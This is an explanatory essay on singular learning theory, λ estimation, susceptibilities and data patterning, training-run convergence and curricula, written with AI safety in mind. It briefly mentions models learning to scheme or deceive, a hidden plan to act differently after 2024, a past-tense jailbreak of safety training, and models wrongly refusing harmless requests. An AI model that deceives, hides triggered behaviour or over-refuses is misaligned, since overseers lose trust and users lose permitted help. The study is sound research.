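Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner gives every possible setting of the weights a probability, instead of choosing one setting, and shifts probability towards the settings that predict the data well. After n samples, it multiplies each setting's starting probability by e^(−nL), where L is that setting's average loss, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

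The total probability of a region of weights depends on how good its best settings are and on how many settings are nearly as good. "Nearly as good" here means within about 1/n of the best loss, since anything much worse gets a heavy penalty. The volume of those settings is roughly (1/n)^λ, so the region's total is roughly e^(−nL)·n^(−λ). The *free energy* F of the region is minus the logarithm of this total:

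F ≈ n·L + λ·log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises complexity. Because n grows much faster than log n, accuracy matters more as data accumulates.

Suppose region A has loss 0.30 and λ = 5, while region B is slightly more accurate and much more complex, with loss 0.29 and λ = 25. Using natural logarithms, their free energies are:

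| Samples n | F of A | F of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 334.5 | 462.7 | A |
| 10,000 | 3,046.1 | 3,130.3 | A |
| 19,800 | 5,989.5 | 5,989.3 | B, barely |
| 30,000 | 9,051.5 | 8,957.7 | B |

B becomes more probable than A where 0.01n = 20·log n, at about 19,800 samples. The switch is abrupt. At 19,000 samples A is about 1,100 times as probable as B, and at 20,600 samples B is about 1,500 times as probable as A. The formula omits some smaller terms, which could move the crossing point by a thousand samples or more, but it shows how a learner that receives data at a steady rate can change suddenly from one kind of solution to another.

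### Does this apply to gradient descent?

Developers instead train networks with gradient descent, which follows a single set of weights, so there is no spread of probability to shift from one region to another. In the example, the weights might move from A to B long before 19,800 samples because the loss falls steadily along the path, or stay in A indefinitely because every route to B passes through weights with higher loss.

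In their 2023 agenda, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues acknowledge that a training run is like a single particle, which physicists wouldn't describe as undergoing a phase transition. They still conjecture that most sudden changes in training are related to those in Bayesian learning, because the same loss landscape governs both. Some evidence for this comes from very small networks, where both Bayesian learning and gradient descent switch rapidly between ways of encoding the data.

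In a later review of the agenda, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, called the gap one of two missing pieces. She noted that exact Bayesian learning requires too much computation, so the theory needs to be extended to gradient descent or another practical procedure. She was broadly enthusiastic, and thought the theory could become the right one for deep learning if someone supplied both missing pieces. But she doubted that phase transitions deserved their central place. She thought it mattered more that the theory might explain why networks generalise as they do, with or without sudden changes.

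Nobody has established the link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning, which Wang and Murfet (2026) still describe as a hypothesis in *Patterning*. This weakens the theory as an explanation of why stages occur. But λ could still be a useful measurement if it correlates with other things people can check, just as thermometers were useful before anyone knew what heat was.

### How researchers estimate λ

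Nobody can calculate the volume V(ε) directly in a network with millions of weights. The standard method samples the neighbourhood with a random walk, and Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, describe it in detail:

1. Load a checkpoint with weights w* and measure its loss.
2. Move the weights in small random steps. Each step combines a push towards lower loss, a pull of strength γ back towards w*, and random noise.
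3. Record the loss at every step, and average it over the walk and over several separate walks.
4. Subtract the loss at w*, and multiply by nβ, where β sets how strongly the walk favours low loss.

As a formula, the estimate is

λ̂ = nβ·(average loss on the walk − loss at w*)

If the loss is w² and the walk has no pull, its positions follow a bell curve, and their average loss is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives the correct value, 1/2. In a more degenerate landscape, the walk reaches low-loss weights more easily, so the estimate is smaller.

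The estimate depends on the settings. If the steps are too large, the values diverge, and if they are too small, the walk ends before it has explored the neighbourhood of w*. If the pull is too weak, the walk leaves that neighbourhood for a better solution and no longer measures it. Settings that work on the final checkpoint can fail on an early one. The method also requires a lot of computation. Tracking λ through the training of one tiny language model took about 200 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

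A deeper problem is that the theory defines λ only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network mid-training is usually not at one. The estimates are stable anyway if the pull is strong enough, but Hoogland and colleagues say that explaining why is an open problem. No one knows the true λ of a transformer, either. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trust the ordering of their estimates more than the values. If one component scores higher than another, they expect it to be more complex.

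### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues tested whether the λ estimates reflect real changes inside a model. They trained a small two-layer language model, with about 3 million weights, for 50,000 steps and estimated λ at many checkpoints. They used plateaus, where the curve briefly levels off, to divide training into five stages, then looked for changes inside the model that matched those stages.

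Transformers process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. An *attention head* is a component that selects which earlier tokens to draw information from. The most important structure in this model was the *induction circuit*, which continues repeated sequences. For example, if the name "Dursley" has already appeared once, the model can use the circuit to complete the name when its first piece appears again. The circuit needs two kinds of attention head. One draws information from the previous token, and the other, the *induction head*, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

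An earlier version of the paper, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), gives the size of the change in each stage:

| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated λ | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | To predict from the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common short sequences, and the use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Heads that look at the previous token |
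| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing significant found |

The loss falls throughout, while the estimate of λ rises, dips and rises again. Five runs with different seeds all showed the first four stages. The heads that would later make up the induction circuit began to connect in the second stage, before any measurable change in the model's outputs or in what those heads attended to.

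The second model was smaller still, with about 50,000 weights. It received pairs of numbers that followed a hidden linear rule and had to predict the next value. It learned to do this by step 40,000, and from then until step 320,000 it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Over the same period, the estimate of λ fell sharply and many weights near the output shrank to zero. The loss on typical inputs did not reveal the decline on large ones. A developer who had kept the checkpoints could go back to an earlier, more robust model.

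These are good results for the method, but they don't show that λ causes anything, and Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that it does. They found the stages first and then looked for changes to match them, which makes some matches easier to find. The induction circuit was already well known, so its appearance shows that the method can find a structure researchers knew to look for. The dips in λ are awkward for the theory, because in the standard example, like the one with regions A and B, complexity rises at each transition.

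Someone with only the final weights could find the induction heads and discover the weakness on large inputs through testing. With the checkpoints, they could also see when each arose and what else was changing at the time.

### Smaller changes, one component at a time

A λ for the whole network can miss small changes, such as a change to one head out of sixteen. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce visible plateaus, which is close to the first item in the 2023 agenda's list of ways it might fail.

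Wang and colleagues responded by measuring λ for parts of the network. In their *weight-refined* LLC, the random walk changes only the weights of one attention head. In the *data-refined* version, they measure the loss on one kind of data, such as computer code, instead of the whole training mixture. They applied both to the same kind of two-layer language model.

The heads had similar curves early in training, but the curves then separated. When the researchers grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the jobs the heads ended up doing. In the second layer, heads with a low λ tended to perform simple procedures, such as induction or matching brackets, while heads with a high λ had memorised many sequences of tokens. So at least in this model, λ seems to agree with a common-sense idea of how long a description of each head would need to be.

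The two induction heads had almost the same λ at the end of training, but when λ was measured on code, one head's value was clearly higher. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, and checked by switching each head off. As expected, the examples where the model's predictions worsened most without this head contained more punctuation and special characters.

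The researchers say that following the curves over time was crucial to their method. That is plausible for another of their findings, a circuit spanning both layers that predicts longer sequences. They expected the two layers to start working together on such sequences around the third stage, when the model's behaviour begins to differ from that of a one-layer model. To test this, they compared the heads' curves for simple sequences with their overall curves, which did begin to diverge at about that time. But the difference between the two induction heads is visible at the final checkpoint, so a researcher could have found it with the same tool and no training history. Some of the credit for studying development therefore belongs to a new way of measuring finished networks.

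### Susceptibilities

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) borrowed the idea of a *susceptibility* from physics, where it describes how much a material responds to an outside influence such as a magnetic field. Here the influence is a small change in the training data, and the response is a change in one component of the network.

Nobody has to retrain the network to estimate it. The researcher runs a random walk around the trained weights, moving only the component in question, and records two numbers at each step. One is how far the overall loss has risen. The other is the loss on one particular token, minus the average loss. The susceptibility is

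χ = −covariance(rise in overall loss, loss on this token − average loss)

The number for a token and a component is positive if the overall loss tends to rise when the model gets relatively better at that token. In that case, giving the token more weight in training would raise the component's measure. Repeating this for every attention head gives each token a list of numbers, one per head, that describes which parts of the network respond to it and how.

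In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) computed 780,000 of these lists for Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million weights. Tokens with similar lists formed clusters that people could recognise, including words that start sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax. About half of the clusters matched features that a sparse autoencoder had found in a larger model from the same family. This agreement is encouraging because the two methods work very differently. It is unclear whether the other half are real structures that the autoencoder missed or patterns that play little part in the model's computation.

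### Choosing data to produce a structure

If susceptibilities predict how a network's structure responds to data, a designer could use them in reverse. Wang and Murfet call this *patterning*. Write dh for a small change in the mixture of training data, and dμ for the resulting change in the measures of the network's components. Then

dμ = χ·dh

where χ is now the whole table of susceptibilities. To find the data that would produce a desired change, they invert the table:

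dh = χ†·dμ

Here χ† is the pseudoinverse of χ. It gives the smallest change in the data that would produce the desired change in the measures, if one exists. Suppose one extra unit of repeated phrases moves the measure of an induction circuit by 2, while one extra unit of code moves the measure of a bracket-matching circuit by 0.5, and neither affects the other circuit. Moving each measure by 1 then takes half a unit of phrases and two units of code. Structures that respond weakly need large changes to the data, but the equation is accurate only for small changes.

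In their first experiment, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to pick out the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit in the two-layer language model. They then trained four new models at each of four settings, with those tokens counting zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Induction heads almost completely failed to form when the tokens counted for nothing. When the tokens counted four times as much, the heads formed earlier, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. This fits the prediction, though it is not very surprising that a model rarely learns to continue repeated sequences when they no longer count. The intervention also somewhat affected how the models responded to word endings, numbers and brackets.

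The second experiment, which is closer to the problem of the maze agent, trained small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly formed. A model could learn the real rule, that every closing parenthesis must match an earlier opening one, or it could just check that there are equal numbers of each. The string "))((" passes that check but breaks the real rule. Wang and Murfet left all such strings out of the training data, so both rules gave the right answer for every training string, just as "go to red things" and "go to diamonds" were both right when every object was a red diamond.

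They measured susceptibilities in 30 trained models, some of which had learned one rule and some the other, and looked for training strings whose effect on λ differed greatly between the two groups. They then made more strings of these kinds and trained 100 new models on each version of the data. The score is the proportion of strings like "))((" that a model correctly rejects, so it is near 1 for models that learned the real rule and near 0 for models that learned counting.

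| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| With extra strings that are almost correctly nested | 0.004 |
| With extra strings that have almost equal counts | 0.497 |

The first set of extra strings raised λ for the real rule and left it nearly unchanged for counting, as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. The second set also worked, but not by making counting more complex, as intended. Instead, λ fell for both rules, and fell further for the real one. Wang and Murfet suspect the change to the data was too large for their linear equation.

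This is still an impressive degree of control, since no string in any version of the training data distinguishes the two rules. The result supports the shaping claim for the content of experience, but it doesn't test the effect of order, because the researchers fixed the data mixture before training began. In Biderman and colleagues' terms, the experiment is a first attempt at design, and it didn't involve watching the new models develop.

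A limitation is that Wang and Murfet used the held-out strings to tell which of the 30 models had learned which rule. A designer who already has examples that separate the intended goal from the unintended one could often add them to the training data. Patterning would be most valuable where nobody has such examples, or where training on them would be unsafe, but the method as tested needs at least a few for measurement.

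### Doubts about its use for safety

The hope behind the 2023 agenda was that developers would one day detect dangerous structure forming, such as a disposition to deceive, and stop training before it was complete. Many people who work on safety would rather work on safeguards for existing models. Biderman and colleagues accept that such safeguards are often necessary, but argue that they keep failing in similar ways. For example, someone can get round a model's safety training by putting a forbidden question in the past tense. They argue that studying training might prevent the underlying problems.

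That reply doesn't show that singular learning theory is the right way to study training. The theory gives a reason to expect low-λ solutions, but it doesn't explain why the desired solution would be the low-λ one in a particular architecture. This gap is close to Kosoy's second missing piece, an account of what is special about real network architectures. Most of the models trained on the original parentheses data learned to count, so any bias towards simple solutions mostly favoured the wrong rule.

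Researchers also have to interpret any change they detect, as Hoogland and colleagues note, and Wang and Murfet say that the connection between their measurements and safety-relevant behaviour needs further study. Suppose the maze agent already has one feature for red and another for diamonds, and late in training its movements come to depend on the red feature instead of the diamond feature. This may require changing only a few weights, and the agent still earns full reward in every training maze. Such a change could determine what the agent does outside training without producing a plateau in the curve for λ.

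## The case that the finished model matters and its history does not

When the agent comes to rely on red late in training, its weights come to connect the red feature to its movements. A sceptic would conclude that the weights are the place to look for this reliance.

But this only shows that the information is somewhere in the weights. A compiled program determines everything a computer does when running it, yet engineers still find it much easier to work from the source code. The sceptic needs a further argument, and there are two good candidates. One is that differences in training history have little lasting effect, because the data, the architecture and the biases of gradient descent lead different runs to similar solutions. The other is that developers can make a network easier to interpret directly, through its architecture or its loss, without controlling its training data.

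### Why different routes might reach the same solution

In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, Joe Carlsmith discusses whether training would produce deceptive models, and raises the possibility that enough training would lead to the same kind of solution whatever had happened earlier. A network has so many weights that gradient descent may nearly always find some way towards the kind of solution it favours.

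An Alignment Forum post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, adds two mechanisms. Circuits that form late may replace earlier ones, and there may be only one good way to divide the world into concepts for a given task. The post leaves open whether training works like this. If it does, testing or correcting a model halfway through training would achieve little, because later training could undo the result.

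In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested whether the training path matters by comparing gradient descent with random sampling, which has no training path. Random sampling draws random weights repeatedly and keeps only the networks that get every training example right. This would take far too long in practice, so they estimated its results with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that closely approximates very wide networks.

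In their main experiment, the researchers trained a network on 10,000 images to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They recorded its answers on 100 new images and treated each of the 2^100 (about 10^30) possible patterns of answers as a different function. They trained the network a million times from different random weights and drew a million samples from the Gaussian process. The two sets shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. The correlation also appeared with other optimisers, architectures and datasets, such as film reviews, though the match was not always as close.

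Both methods usually find the same functions because those functions correspond to far more settings of the weights than others do. This agreement is evidence for the link between gradient descent and Bayesian learning that singular learning theory depends on, at least for behaviour. We can infer little about legibility from it, because a "function" here is only a list of 100 answers, and networks with the same outputs can differ internally as much as the two skull networks did.

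### Fifty runs of the same language models

For language models, the best evidence comes from training the same model repeatedly. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, did this with five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Including the original runs, they had ten of each size. Each run used a different random seed, which changed both the starting weights and the shuffling of the training documents.

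The shuffle made little difference to accuracy or probe results. Most runs of a given size ended with similar accuracy. Probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech, gave similar results across seeds, and the information appeared at about the same time.

The runs agreed much less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

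κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 to the end of training, κ was around 0.5. If a question has four options and the models choose each equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means they give the same answer about 62.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement probably comes from guessing, since many of the questions are hard for models this small. Still, two runs with nearly equal scores may get quite different questions right.

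Two runs of the largest model were outliers, with sudden jumps in loss and worse final scores. Statistics of their weights departed from the usual pattern long before their scores fell, which seems to be a good reason to keep checkpoints. But the researchers needed checkpoints from at least the first 120,000 of a run's 143,000 steps to predict its final score reliably, and by then a developer could almost as easily wait for the finished model.

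Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that five of the seeds gave to each possible next token. The runs became more alike until about step 256, when they were mostly predicting common words regardless of context. They then became less alike until about step 2,000, as they learned to use context in different ways. After that, runs of the larger models slowly became more alike again, but runs of the smallest ended about as different as they had started. The loss fell throughout, so the runs were improving at prediction even while they became less alike.

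The larger models reconverged faster, which favours the sceptic, because the models people worry about are far larger than these. But five model sizes, all below half a billion weights, are weak evidence about much larger ones. The convergence was also uneven, as runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" but finished further apart on rare words than they had been before training.

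### The same algorithm in different places

Similar predictions could still come from different circuits. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuits behind four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. The task they studied in most detail was completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The models mostly did this in three steps. Some attention heads detected the repeated name, others passed on a signal to avoid it, and a final group copied the remaining name or suppressed the repeated one.

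To measure how much each step contributed, Tigges and colleagues disrupted the connections between these groups of heads and compared the effect with that of disrupting everything that could influence the same point in the network. The groups generally accounted for more than half of the effect, and the final group for more than 70%. These figures stayed fairly stable from the circuit's formation to the end of training, even though individual heads changed function. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion.

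Biderman and colleagues use this result to argue for studying checkpoints, but a sceptic can fairly draw the opposite conclusion. The algorithm is the part that lasts, and someone who studied only the final model could find it. They would also find the heads that currently carry it out, which they need to know to modify that model.

But Tigges and colleagues studied only one training run for each model size, and all the runs used the same data in the same order. Their result therefore shows that an algorithm can persist through further training and appear in models of different sizes, but not that different training histories produce the same algorithm. They also warn that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

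Studies that compare training seeds fill part of this gap. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) finds that attention heads that attend to the previous token emerge at around step 1,000 across Pythia seeds, but in different positions in the model. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares four seeds of the small two-layer model from the previous section. The large-scale patterns in their susceptibilities were very similar, and the biggest differences appeared after the components began to specialise.

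In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) treat shared representations as a regularity that such a theory should explain. They expect the theory to describe coarse statistics instead of every detail, much as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. If coarse statistics are enough to understand an agent, convergence between runs supports the sceptic's view that its training history does not matter for interpreting it.

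### Where runs settle into different mechanisms

Runs differ more at the level of individual attention heads. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 versions of small GPT-2-style models, most of them 50 times each. To compare two runs, they gave both the same prompts and recorded which tokens each head attended to. They matched every head in one run with the most similar head in the same layer of the other and scored the similarity, with 1 meaning identical attention patterns.

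In a model with eight layers, the average score was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads usually score above zero, and a score of 0.70 may reflect a bigger difference than it seems to. The scores also fell as prompts got longer. Most circuit researchers look for heads with particular functions, and a head they describe in one run may have no close counterpart in the next.

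Bali and colleagues found that the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output, was more stable than the heads. Different heads may therefore add up to similar totals. But they used a different similarity measure for the residual stream, so it is hard to judge how much more stable it was.

A different attention pattern doesn't necessarily mean a different algorithm, so runs that learn different rules are stronger evidence against convergence. Wang and Murfet trained parentheses models on identical data, and some learned to match brackets while others only counted them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze agents acquired different preferences when only the seed changed. Biderman and colleagues cite work in which clusters of text classifiers that generalised differently used different internal mechanisms.

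Training runs seem to converge when the data determines the solution and to diverge when it doesn't. In the parentheses and maze experiments, the training data left more than one good option. Fehlauer and colleagues' result for rare words also fits this pattern, since each model has few examples of them to learn from. The pattern counts against the sceptic in the case of an agent that might want red things or diamonds, because the data doesn't determine which it learns to want.

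Deliberate changes to training history may also affect the finished model more than random ones do. If developers shuffle a huge dataset at random, every run gets nearly the same mixture of text at every stage, so two shuffles resemble each other far more than either resembles a curriculum that teaches arithmetic before calculus. Almost every random start could lead to the same solution even if a simple early intervention would have led to a different one. Agreement between seeds therefore shows that random variation matters little, but it doesn't show whether a deliberately chosen curriculum would matter.

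### Building legibility into the network

The other sceptical argument is that developers who want legible structure can train for it directly, as Sheppard and colleagues did when they added a term to the loss and got more regular butterfly features. This argument still works if history has lasting effects.

The most ambitious attempt is a company's own. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. The company first built an automatic annotator that labelled more than a trillion tokens of text, using a list of over 33,000 concepts. It then placed a module between the main network and the output layer. This module represents the network's final activations as a sum of three parts:

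h = k + u + r

Here k contains the known concepts, which training pushes to match the labels. The second part, u, contains concepts that the model discovers without labels, and r is the residual, or whatever is left over. The score for a possible output token y is the product of h with that token's weights W_y, so it splits exactly:

score(y) = k·W_y + u·W_y + r·W_y

If the score for "rose" is 6, for example, the known concept of gardening might contribute 3, an unlabelled concept 2, and the residual 1. Someone who wants less gardening in the output can turn down the gardening concept without retraining the model.

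The module makes up 4% of the model's weights. Guide Labs trained models with and without it across three orders of magnitude of computing power, and reports that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. On benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differed from Steerling-8B in other ways, so the comparison of models with and without the module is better evidence of its effect on performance.

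Guide Labs also reports that larger models were more interpretable. They predicted the labelled concepts more accurately, separated known from unknown concepts better and relied less on the residual. If independent researchers confirm this, it will seriously undermine the idea that legible models need carefully ordered experience. But the company chose the measures, and the models were directly trained on at least one of them, predicting concept labels, so larger models would usually be expected to do better on it.

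In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the computation itself. They forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. Then they took simple tasks, such as closing a Python string with the right kind of quotation mark, and removed every part of the model that the task didn't need. What remained was often small enough for a person to trace. The overhead was much higher than Guide Labs reports, since they estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. They also struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

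*Gradient routing*, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls where a network learns something. The designer gives each weight i a mask m_i that depends on the training example x, and the update becomes

θ_i,new = θ_i,old − η·m_i(x)·∂L/∂θ_i

A mask of 0 prevents the example from changing that weight, and a mask of 1 lets the weight learn from it as usual. A designer could send updates from episodes with diamonds to one part of the maze agent and updates from all other episodes to another part. In one demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to store the digits 0 to 4 in one half of its internal code and 5 to 9 in the other. The method requires someone to know which examples involve which ability, and it may reduce performance because it restricts which parts of the network can learn from which data.

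Even a routine choice of optimiser can make training runs more consistent. Bali and colleagues replaced Adam, a common form of gradient descent, with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Attention heads in their deeper models became considerably more alike across random seeds, with almost no loss in performance. An explanation of one run is then more likely to apply to the next, although no individual head becomes easier to understand.

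### The cost of arranging experience

The sceptic can also argue that improving interpretability tools is more practical than changing how models are trained. To compare two orders of pretraining, developers have to pay for pretraining twice, and probably several more times to average over seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million weights because of the computing cost, although they were only changing the seed. Researchers can try a new tool on the same finished model as often as they like. An improved tool also works on models that already exist, including those whose developers kept no checkpoints.

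This favours tools for finished models over curricula, but it also counts against built-in legibility, since a developer can't go back and add a concept module at the start of a finished training run. Guide Labs rejects the usual tools, arguing that ordinary training doesn't push a network to make the tools' explanations valid. So the people who would leave the curriculum alone disagree about what to do instead.

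### What imposed structure can miss

A network can satisfy a constraint on its structure without becoming easy to understand. Steerling-8B's output score splits exactly into contributions from concepts, but the main network computes those concepts before they reach the module. If the maze agent had such a module, it might show that "red" contributed to a move, but not how the agent decided that something was red. An agent that relied on the green colour channel could produce the same result.

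The list of concepts is another weak point. Guide Labs built it from tags that describe the contents of documents, so it should cover topics such as gardening well, but it is unlikely to include a plan to behave differently once the year is 2024. The model could represent such a plan among the unknown concepts or in the residual, where an analyst would have to use the same tools as on any other network.

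Sparse models have simpler circuits, but a developer who deploys an ordinary model because it is more capable still has to explain that model, which may do the task differently. Gradient routing controls which weights certain examples update, but it doesn't guarantee that the network learns the concept the designer had in mind when choosing those examples.

None of this shows that a better curriculum would help. The parentheses models would suit a contest between two teams of analysts, one with checkpoints and one with only the final weights. Both teams would have to say which rule each model had learned before anyone tested it on strings like "))((". If the team without checkpoints did just as well, checkpoints would be unnecessary for this problem.

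Researchers could compare curricula to built-in legibility by training one network with a concept module and another on carefully ordered data, using the same total data and computation. They would plant a shortcut that isn't on the list of concepts and see in which network it is easier to find. To test whether the effects of training history last, they would train networks on different orders of the same data, then give them all the same further training for a long time. The sceptic predicts that the internal differences between the networks will fade.

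## Does the order of training change the structure that is learned?

In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on two tasks using different schedules. Networks trained mostly on one task at first came to handle the two tasks in partly different components, while networks trained equally on both from the start handled them in the same component. This is the most direct evidence so far for the shaping claim, although one of the paper's two experiments changed more than the order of training.

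### Copying the first symbol or the last

Each input in the first experiment has four worked examples and a question. An example is a five-symbol string followed by a colon and an answer. In "kqzbn:k" the answer is the first symbol, and in "oebmq:q" it is the last. All four examples follow the same rule, which the network has to infer from the examples alone and apply to the new string in the question. This is *in-context learning*, in which a network works out what to do from examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

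The networks were two-layer transformers trained for 120 *epochs* (passes through 20,000 sequences). On the *balanced* schedule, half of the sequences followed each rule throughout training. On the *imbalanced* schedule, 90% of the sequences at first required the last symbol, and this share gradually fell to 50%.

All 100 networks trained on the imbalanced schedule learned both rules well enough to answer at least 90% of new questions correctly, but only 22 of the 100 trained on the balanced schedule did. The other 78 quickly learned that the answer was either the first or the last symbol, which made them about 50% accurate, and then memorised the training sequences. When Bruijns and colleagues generated new sequences for every epoch, 19 of 20 networks succeeded on the imbalanced schedule and none of 20 on the balanced one.

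They then fine-tuned the successful networks to refuse one of the tasks. This setup imitates a problem with language models, which sometimes refuse harmless requests after developers train them to refuse harmful ones. In 90% of the fine-tuning sequences the correct output was a refusal, and the other 10% were ordinary examples of the task the network was supposed to keep performing. Networks from the imbalanced schedule rarely refused the wrong task, while those from the balanced schedule often did early in fine-tuning and then recovered.

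### Which components do the copying

Each layer of these transformers has attention heads and a *feed-forward block*, which processes the information at each token separately. Bruijns and colleagues removed the second layer's attention by replacing its output with an average, then measured how well the networks did each task. The last two rows of this table are calculations for comparison.

| | Copy last | Copy first | Gap |
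|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalanced schedule, attention removed | 99.1% | 2.06% | 97 points |
| Balanced schedule, attention removed | 42.9% | 51.9% | 9 points |
| Always answering with the last symbol | 100% | 2% | 98 points |
| Choosing first or last at random | 51% | 51% | 0 points |

The 2% comes from strings whose first and last symbols happen to match, which is one in 50 because there are 50 symbols.

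The networks from the imbalanced schedule behave almost exactly like a network that always copies the last symbol. This makes the 97-point gap harder to interpret. It could mean that these networks have a separate circuit that detects the copy-last task. It could also mean that they copy the last symbol by default, because their early training contained little else, and use second-layer attention to override the default. Without that attention, a network with this default would still score about 99% on copy-last questions, even though it could no longer distinguish the two tasks.

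The 9-point gap is also an average over networks. If some of the balanced networks fell back on the first symbol and others on the last, individual networks could still have large gaps.

Activation patching helps with both problems. The researchers took a sequence that a network answered correctly and changed the answers in its four examples to follow the other rule, so the network switched rules and got the original question wrong. They then restored one component's activations from the original run and measured how much of the lost accuracy returned:

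recovery = (patched accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy)

For instance, networks from the imbalanced schedule scored 99.6% on clean copy-first sequences and 3.8% on corrupted ones. Restoring the *keys* in second-layer attention, which help determine the tokens it draws from, raised the score on corrupted sequences to 81.6%, recovering about 81% of the drop.

| Restored activations | Imbalanced, copy first | Imbalanced, copy last | Balanced, copy first | Balanced, copy last |
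|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys in second-layer attention | 81% | 39% | 100% | 99% |
| Input to the second feed-forward block | 55% | 89% | 0% | 0% |

The balanced networks use a single route for both tasks, and the figures barely vary between networks. In the imbalanced networks, the feed-forward block helps select the copy-last answer, so these networks have more than a default and an override.

But the two routes overlap. Restoring the feed-forward block recovers over half of the copy-first accuracy, though this varies widely between networks. Restoring the keys together with the *values*, the information that attention copies across, recovers both tasks completely on either schedule. Bruijns and colleagues therefore describe the separation as a difference in each task's main route. These results don't settle whether two overlapping routes are easier to understand than one shared route.

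The difference matters for fine-tuning because refusal used the components that already did the task. Patching the keys alone could trigger a refusal in the balanced networks, while the feed-forward block also contributed in the imbalanced ones. This supports the explanation that the wrong refusals came from the tasks sharing components, since training a shared component to refuse one task is likely to affect the other.

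### Was it the order or the mixture?

The imbalanced schedule also changed the total amount of practice on each task. It stayed at 90% copy-last for 10 epochs, fell steadily for 80, and remained at 50% for the last 30. The average share of copy-last sequences was therefore

(10 × 90% + 80 × 70% + 30 × 50%) / 120 ≈ 67%

The balanced networks had 50%. Unequal practice could have separated the tasks even if the sequences had come in random order.

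Bruijns and colleagues tested constant mixtures of 15:85 and 85:15, but not 67:33. All five networks trained on each mixture learned both rules, though more slowly than with the shifting schedule, and they made fewer wrong refusals than the balanced networks. So a changing mixture isn't necessary for either benefit. The researchers call the constant mixtures an implicit curriculum because the network learns the common task before the rare one, much as the linear theory of stages would suggest.

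The order in which the network learns the tasks may therefore be what matters, whether it comes from the schedule or from the proportions. The researchers didn't report ablations or patching for the constant mixtures, so we don't know whether those networks also had separate routes.

A better test of order would start with 90% copy-last sequences and end with 90% copy-first ones, so that the total was 50:50. Researchers could compare the resulting circuits with those from a constant 50:50 mixture. A constant 67:33 run would separately test whether the original schedule had any effect beyond that of its total mixture.

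Another weakness of the circuit comparison is that it includes every imbalanced network but only the 22 balanced networks that learned both tasks. Excluding the others is reasonable, since there is no point in looking for the circuit behind an ability that a network lacks. But the successful balanced networks may be unusual. They also tended to learn the tasks later, so they had less time to refine their circuits before training ended.

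In further runs with other training settings, some balanced networks did develop specialised components, and these networks also made fewer wrong refusals. The tasks can therefore separate without an imbalanced schedule. The correlation between specialisation and the peak rate of wrong refusals was −0.70 across all the two-layer runs, but only −0.21 in four-layer networks. Squaring these figures suggests that specialisation accounts for about 49% of the variation in the smaller networks and 4% in the larger ones. The calculation pools the two schedules, so other differences between them may explain part of even the stronger correlation.

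### Rule-breaking sentences with the total held fixed

The second experiment controls for the mixture. Bruijns and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on short descriptions of people, such as "This person is named Bob, lives in Paris, speaks French". Five rules restricted which attributes could appear together. One required anyone named Alice to be a builder. Another, with higher priority, required anyone with a pet crane to be a doctor, even if they were named Alice.

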